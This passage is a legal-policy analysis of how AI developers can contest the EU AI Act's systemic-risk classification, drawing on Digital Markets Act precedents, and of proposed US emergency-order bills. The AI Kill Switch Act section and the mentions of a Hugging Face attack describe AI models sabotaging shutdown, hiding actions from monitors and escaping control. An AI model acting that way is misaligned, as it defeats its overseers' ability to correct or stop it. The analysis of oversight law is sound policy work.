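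If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear the provider's reply and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider has to meet the extra duties while it waits. If the rebuttal succeeds, those duties end only from the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been substantially wrong or incomplete.

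### Designation and the six-month wait

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied user reach for the Commission's research centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Reach affects how much harm a failure could do, but a widely used model isn't necessarily capable.

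A provider that has waited six months and has new reasons can request reassessment, but the text on the European Commission's website requires the Commission only to take the request into account, not to reassess the model. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. In the earlier example of a model that earns its value over 300 days, a provider designated on the first day could not request reassessment until 60% of that value was gone.

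Reassessment is unsuitable for correcting an original mistake because the request must give new reasons. If the Commission misread a benchmark score, the score is not new, so the provider would have to sue within two months or hope that the Commission corrected itself. Providers can also request reassessment only for models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider whose rebuttal failed, even if the leading models later become far more capable than its own.

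The Commission decides on both rebuttals and reassessments, so the Act provides for reconsideration and judicial review but not an administrative appeal to a separate body. The European Medicines Agency's committee also re-examines its own refusals, but it has to appoint a new rapporteur to do so. The Commission could ask its scientific panel for advice on a rebuttal, but Article 52 does not require this. EU courts generally defer to the Commission on complex technical questions, though they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete.

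### Contested thresholds in the EU's other digital laws

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 competition law for large platforms, is the best guide to how such disputes might go. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if the company passes a financial threshold and has a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The AI Act's rebuttal clause is almost identical to the one in the Digital Markets Act, which is also the source of the "manifestly" test. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, also imposes extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users, but it has no rebuttal clause.

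| Service | Company's main argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| iMessage (Apple) | Businesses make little use of it to reach customers | Commission decided not to designate it, February 2024 |
| Bing and Edge (Microsoft) | Google's rival services are far larger | Commission decided not to designate them, February 2024 |
| TikTok (ByteDance) | It is a challenger with modest European revenue | General Court upheld the designation, July 2024 |
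| Zalando | Many users never see other sellers' products | General Court upheld the designation, September 2025 |
| Amazon Store | Marketplaces do not create systemic risks | General Court upheld the designation, November 2025 |

Apple and Microsoft persuaded the Commission that their services were less important than their user numbers suggested. Microsoft's Bing and Edge had enough users to meet the thresholds, but they were small next to Google's search engine and browser. The Commission accepted this after investigating for about five months. It had already accepted similar arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser without a full investigation. A provider whose model was far behind the leading ones could make much the same case under the AI Act.

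ByteDance argued that its global value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was challenging established platforms. The General Court, the EU's lower court, found that TikTok had already grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and that young people used it especially heavily. The court also found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but held that they would not have changed the result. ByteDance then appealed to the Court of Justice.

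Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside other companies' products, and only the second activity makes it a platform. It had about 83 million monthly users and estimated, from the other companies' share of sales, that about 30 million of them should count. But it could not identify which users had seen those companies' listings, so the court allowed the Commission to count everyone. An AI provider could have the same difficulty if it argued that part of its recorded computing power went into failed experiments but had no logs to show how much.

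Amazon challenged the threshold itself. The court found that lawmakers had wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that very large marketplaces posed systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal products. Zalando and Amazon said they would appeal.

These cases suggest that companies do better by showing that a presumption does not fit their service than by arguing that it is a bad rule. The courts are also slow. ByteDance waited about ten months after its designation for a ruling, even though the court expedited the case, and Amazon waited almost 31 months. A new AI model could be obsolete by then, although a ruling might still help its provider with the next one.

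The companies had little success with requests for a stay. A judge refused to suspend TikTok's designation in February 2024. Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed it six months later. A provider can't expect much more success under the AI Act, since complying with duties while a case continues does less damage than a ban.

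The Commission has also corrected designations later. In April 2025, 13 months after Meta asked, it removed Facebook Marketplace from the gatekeeper list because the service no longer had 10,000 business users. The Commission can also designate a service that falls below a threshold. In April 2024, it designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few end users to meet the threshold, partly because it had 11 times the required number of business users. This is the closest precedent for designating an AI model that used too little computing power to trigger the presumption.

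### When the classification is too lenient

The AI Act gives outside scientists a formal way to report a model that looks more dangerous than its classification suggests. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so at least 31 must agree. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for a response.

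Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when documents are not enough to show whether a provider is complying with the Act, or when it wants to investigate the systemic risks of a model already classified as having them. Officials might therefore need to designate a model below the compute threshold before they could test it for systemic risk.

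The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. *Article 93* calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. It can also accept a provider's promises and make them legally binding. Anthropic's promises to the American government in June 2026 had no such status.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a systemic risk, or a withdrawal or recall, only "where necessary and appropriate". It also requires "serious and substantiated concern" for risk-reduction measures, but does not repeat those words for a withdrawal or recall. A provider could argue that a withdrawal or recall needs at least as much evidence, and a court might well agree. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) also gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety. These include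 the right to be given reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond before it takes effect.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model providers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. No designation of a model under Annex XIII and no successful rebuttal appears to have become public by early December. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its reasons for accepting or rejecting rebuttals. Without those reasons, a later provider couldn't learn which arguments had worked.

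The AI Office's first formal step was to send questions to model providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it did so on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models have systemic risk. These were "simple" requests for information, the mildest of the office's tools.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, but does not cover disputes over classification under Article 52. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider then receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted,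 apart from the Commission's internal papers, but may not share it with their client.

That arrangement would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when it learned few details of the evidence behind the American order. An outside expert could check how officials ran a test without giving the developer the questions. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging that would record officials' tests of its model. This prevents the provider from coaching the model for the tests, but it also leaves the provider without its own record, so its experts must rely on the Commission's logs if it believes the Commission made a mistake.

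In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The Commission therefore cannot act on a model's danger alone, whereas the American export rules allow this. The regulation sets no end date for such a measure, so a wrongly restricted provider would have to sue or persuade the Commission to lift it.

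The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes, none to the classification of models. The amendments did expand the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the office must send these companies preliminary findings before it rules that they have broken the law. A company such as OpenAI could therefore face one procedure over a model and another over the chatbot built on it.

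The main doubt about enforcement is whether the AI Office has enough people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A small unit could be both too strict and too lenient, by leaving rebuttals unanswered for months and by testing too few of the models that providers say are safe.

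*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. More staff might not have solved this, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market, and so may not have covered the prototype that led the attack.

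The AI Office has opened channels for tips. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one for people who work with AI providers and another for companies that build on other companies' models. The public complaint form covers AI systems rather than models, so a hospital worried about a dangerous model would have to complain about a product built on it or persuade the scientific panel to act.

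### How well computing power predicts danger

Like other compute thresholds, the 10²⁵ figure is easy to apply and hard to dispute. But recital 111 of the Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk, while the Commission's guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". That phrase comes from the guidelines' explanation of a lower threshold, 10²³, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all.

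The threshold becomes too strict as computing gets cheaper. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros to train, and noted that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. As the cost falls, more companies will cross the threshold with models far less advanced than the leading ones. If the leading models used 10²⁷ operations, the translation model in the earlier example would have used about one-seventieth as much, but its provider would still have to notify the Commission and prove its case.

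Better training methods create the opposite error. Suppose each year developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same capability. A dangerous ability that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to develop would take about 10²⁵ a year later and 3 × 10²⁴ the year after that, well below the threshold. A developer could also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve its results by letting it work longer on each task. The presumption would miss all these models, so the Commission would have to notice them and designate them one by one.

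Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare the translation model but miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it to catch those would burden more harmless ones. The Commission could instead keep the figure as a trigger for notification and decide the classification mainly on benchmarks. Article 51 already lets it add benchmarks and requires it to update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text. A provider that considered the figure out of date could cite that requirement in court. This would be a somewhat better argument than Amazon had, but the provider would probably still do better to show that its own model lags behind.

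## American bills on emergency orders and the right to challenge them

The EU wrote its procedure for contesting a classification into law before it needed to use it, but the United States had no such procedure for AI models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export-control letter to take two Anthropic models out of use. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that restricting AI companies through powers not designed for frontier systems, "with no due process for the affected company", is a serious problem that Congress should fix. On 23 July, members of the House introduced two bills that would each create a power to restrict a model in an emergency. The bills differ most in what officials must find before using the power and in what a developer can do about a mistake.

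### Provisional and final orders

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could have applied to the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face if that model's training exceeded the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

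The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the risk leaves no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and the Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in force. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts.

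Under the bill, every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, explain how. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. In June, Commerce lifted its controls without publishing a reason. The bill would have required it to publish one and barred it from keeping the order in force to obtain unrelated promises.

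An order can also be limited to particular users or uses, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, Commerce could have blocked only Fable 5's cybersecurity work until Anthropic had trained its new classifier.

### The June order on this timetable

Suppose Commerce had served its letter of 12 June as a provisional order, without notice.

| Date (2026) | What section 8 would have required or allowed |
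|---|---|
| 12 June | The order takes effect |
| 15 June | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 22 June | Last day for Anthropic to ask for a hearing |
| 26 June | Answer due if Anthropic asked on the first day for the order to be lifted |
| 22 July | Hearing decision due if Anthropic applied on the last day |
| 27 July | The order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
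| 25 October | A final order issued on 27 July lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The real controls lasted 18 days. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first evening, the Secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide. A request to lift the order would have been faster, with an answer due four days before Commerce removed the last controls. Anthropic could have sent its comparison with other models at once and applied again when the new classifier was ready. The Secretary can dismiss a repeat request without full consideration unless it rests largely on new facts.

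All these limits are shorter than the roughly 142 days within which an appeal was worthwhile in the earlier example of a model with a 300-day life. But a 45-day provisional order would remove 15% of that model's value, and a 90-day final order after it would bring the loss to 45%.

The timetable could also accidentally release a dangerous model from restrictions. If the hearing decision came on 28 July, six days late, the provisional order would already have lapsed and the Secretary could no longer issue a final one. The Secretary also could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts. Even a decision on 22 July would leave only five days to complete the final order. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing one short extension with written reasons.

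### What counts as imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That phrase describes when the risk exists, not when the harm would happen. If a model available today might help somebody build a weapon in three years, the Secretary could argue that the risk is already present. A court might apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the definition gives a developer little basis for arguing that the harm is too far off.

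The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the bill does not specify how probable it must be. Suppose a model is worth $500 million over 300 days, so a 45-day suspension costs $75 million. Suspending the model to prevent an incident that would do $1 billion of damage is worthwhile only if the incident has at least a 7.5% chance of happening in those 45 days. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a 0.075% chance would be enough.

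The bill requires the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary does not have to make this comparison before issuing an emergency order. The required finding concerns only the risk, so the Secretary can choose whether to consider the harm a false positive would cause.

### The marginal-risk defence

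Anthropic's main defence in June was that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The bill would make that defence harder to use.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

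The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model here is a general-purpose AI model of any size. A developer could use the exclusion if a textbook or a public database of software flaws contained the same information, but not if the only other sources were GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic could still argue that help from a rival's product is "publicly available", which would put the risk outside the definition even without the exclusion. Commerce would reply that this reading makes the words about foundation models pointless, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, does not settle the question, because it says only that the definition excludes "publicly accessible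 information". Anthropic's other argument, that the flaws were already known, would be stronger if public records described them.

Limiting this defence keeps small increases in danger from adding up as each developer compares its model with the latest rival. But if ten models help attackers equally, suspending only one mostly sends attackers to the other nine. The Secretary could avoid this by restricting all ten at once, though the bill does not require equal treatment.

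### Who judges the evidence

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, whereas in the EU the developer must rebut the presumption against its model. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". American courts often ask whether an agency has "substantial evidence", meaning evidence a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, which can be less than proof that a claim is more likely true than not. If "adequate evidence" means the same, an order could survive a hearing even though the model was probably safe. That may be the right result when a false negative would be catastrophic.

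The right to see the evidence may help developers more. The Secretary must give the developer "all information" used in issuing the order, which in June would have included Amazon's prompts if Commerce had relied on them. The bill lets the Secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex, but has no similar exception for the hearing. Read literally, the bill gives developers access to secret test results, access the courts did not require in the Ralls and Hesai cases. The government would probably resist this. One compromise would be to show the results to outside experts with security clearances.

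The hearing is not independent, because the Secretary issues the order, chooses any hearing officer and makes the final decision after the hearing. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and can ignore the advice. No other department has to be involved. Congress could instead give the decision to a panel outside Commerce and let the panel order a retest at one of the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use for assessing models.

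The bill may also discourage Commerce from publishing how it tests models, because the Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has published methods that bear on the finding.

Developers can request a hearing on a provisional order but not on a renewal, and the number of renewals is unlimited. With two renewals, a restriction could last 315 days, longer than the useful life of the model in the example. Customers have no stated right to a hearing, so a company like Legion LegalTech would have to rely on the developer to make its case.

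Nobody has a right to demand an order against a dangerous model. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to act or reply.

### What a court could do

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on some constitutional claims. If the Secretary withdrew the provisional order or let it lapse, a judge might never examine it. The June controls would have ended within this period, and Legion's lawsuit of 23 June would probably have failed at once.

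The exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly cover a developer's claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish it for public criticism. Anthropic won its California case against the Pentagon partly on such a claim. A judge might still hear the case under *Webster v. Doe*, but the developer would first lose time arguing over whether the judge could hear it.

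Final orders would be easier to challenge than export restrictions, most of which Congress has exempted from ordinary court review. The developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The district court would have to set a schedule within ten days. Review would be deferential, and the judge could set aside an order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

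Suing would not suspend the order, and the judge could grant a stay only after finding the order arbitrary or unlawful. The usual test also weighs the harm to each side, so a developer with a strong case and heavy daily losses could get a stay under that test but not under the bill.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another law for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately.

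This is the bill's most direct protection against a repeat of June, but it depends on the reason officials give. In its letter, Commerce cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. The department could avoid the bill's procedure by sending the same letter again and saying that the danger was serious but not catastrophic, or not imminent. A judge would then have to work out the real reason.

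The clause covers "any action" whose purpose or effect is to limit a model, so it might cover the informal request that delayed GPT-5.6, though it would not help a company afraid to sue.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

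The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it
- concealment by the model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend
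- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage

Requiring an incident prevents orders that rest only on a prediction. It also means that officials who learned that a model could help people make a biological weapon might have to wait for ten deaths before issuing an order. The first three kinds of incident require no harm, however, so an agent that hid a failed step from its monitor could arguably trigger an order, though the response would have to be proportionate.

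*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June order and the Hugging Face attack. The power probably would not have applied to either. People, not the model, caused the jailbreak of Fable 5, and nobody reported harm from it. The Hugging Face attack began during structured testing, though a lawyer could argue that it stopped being a test once the agents left their controlled environment.

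If Commerce's Friday evening letter in June had been an order under this bill, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening to petition for reconsideration. Homeland Security would then have had five days to answer, and silence would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic could also have gone directly to the D.C. Circuit at any time until 11 August.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
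|---|---|---|
| Required finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
| Time to request reconsideration | 10 days for a hearing; any time for a request to lift the order | 48 hours |
| Time to answer | 30 days for a hearing; 14 days for a request to lift the order | 5 days |
| Burden of proof | The government must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing | Not stated |
| Access to the evidence | All information the Secretary used | Not stated |
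| If officials miss the deadline | A provisional order lapses by day 45 | The petition fails and the order continues |
| First chance of court review | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Immediately |
| Stay | Only if a court finds a final order arbitrary or unlawful | Not automatic during reconsideration; no rule for the court |
| End date | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None |

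The bills have opposite defaults when officials do nothing. The FRONTIER Act could let a dangerous model return because Commerce missed a deadline, while the AI Kill Switch Act could keep a safe model offline indefinitely because Homeland Security ignored a petition. Keeping the restriction by default is easier to defend after a real incident, because the incident is evidence of danger, but officials should still have to justify the order again after a set time.

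Neither bill does much about models that anyone can download. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill*, Lieu thinks the bill, as written, would not affect them. A FRONTIER order covers modified versions of a restricted model, but it binds only the developer, related companies, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone else who had already downloaded a copy could keep using it.

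### Objections to the bills

Some critics think the government would have too little power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that a predecessor of the FRONTIER Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A commentary on the July bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that officials would "see a lot, but still only act on large events". Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it did no damage, but the Secretary could restrict a model only if there was a risk of catastrophe. A loss of control could be evidence of that risk, so the report might still lead to an order.

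The harm threshold can also produce odd results. A model with a 90% chance of helping criminals do $500 million of damage has an expected cost of $450 million, but the Secretary could not suspend it under section 8. A model with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage has an expected cost of $20 million, but it would qualify if a court accepted that 1% was material.

Anthropic has proposed almost the same threshold. Its draft bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics complain the draft lets technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The figures resemble those already in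 California's AI laws, but Anthropic, which lost two models for more than two weeks, has an obvious interest in a high threshold.

Hearings and deadlines would not delay the first emergency order under either bill. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model within minutes, without notice or a technical assessment, and the restriction would continue during the hearing. The better argument that these protections are too generous to developers is that preparing for a hearing would take the government's few AI specialists away from assessing the danger. Developers have a stronger complaint, which is that the power could be abused. A Secretary could restrict a model for 45 days on weak evidence, then drop the order and probably avoid any court ruling.

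### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis. Six members from both parties introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists H.R. 9917 as also in committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor.

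*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without its original co-leader, Jay Obernolte, though the two are still talking. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. The deadlines in section 8 could also change before any vote.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, the strongest of the current proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. The Secretary might therefore issue an order before the government had set the safety standards that a developer could use to contest the order.

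The closest Senate counterpart is Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Delay by officials would keep a model off the market under this kind of licensing system, whereas it favours the developer under the FRONTIER Act, which lets a model go on sale unless officials act. A developer waiting for a licence would therefore need a deadline for the decision more than a right to a stay. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would give the government that power.

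The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December, would go further. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. A ban written into a statute could be as hard to correct as the satellite controls were.

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want stricter rules but argues that only a light-touch bill would survive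 a veto. Until Congress passes a law, Commerce can use export controls against an AI model again, and the developer will have no better right to a hearing than Anthropic had in June.
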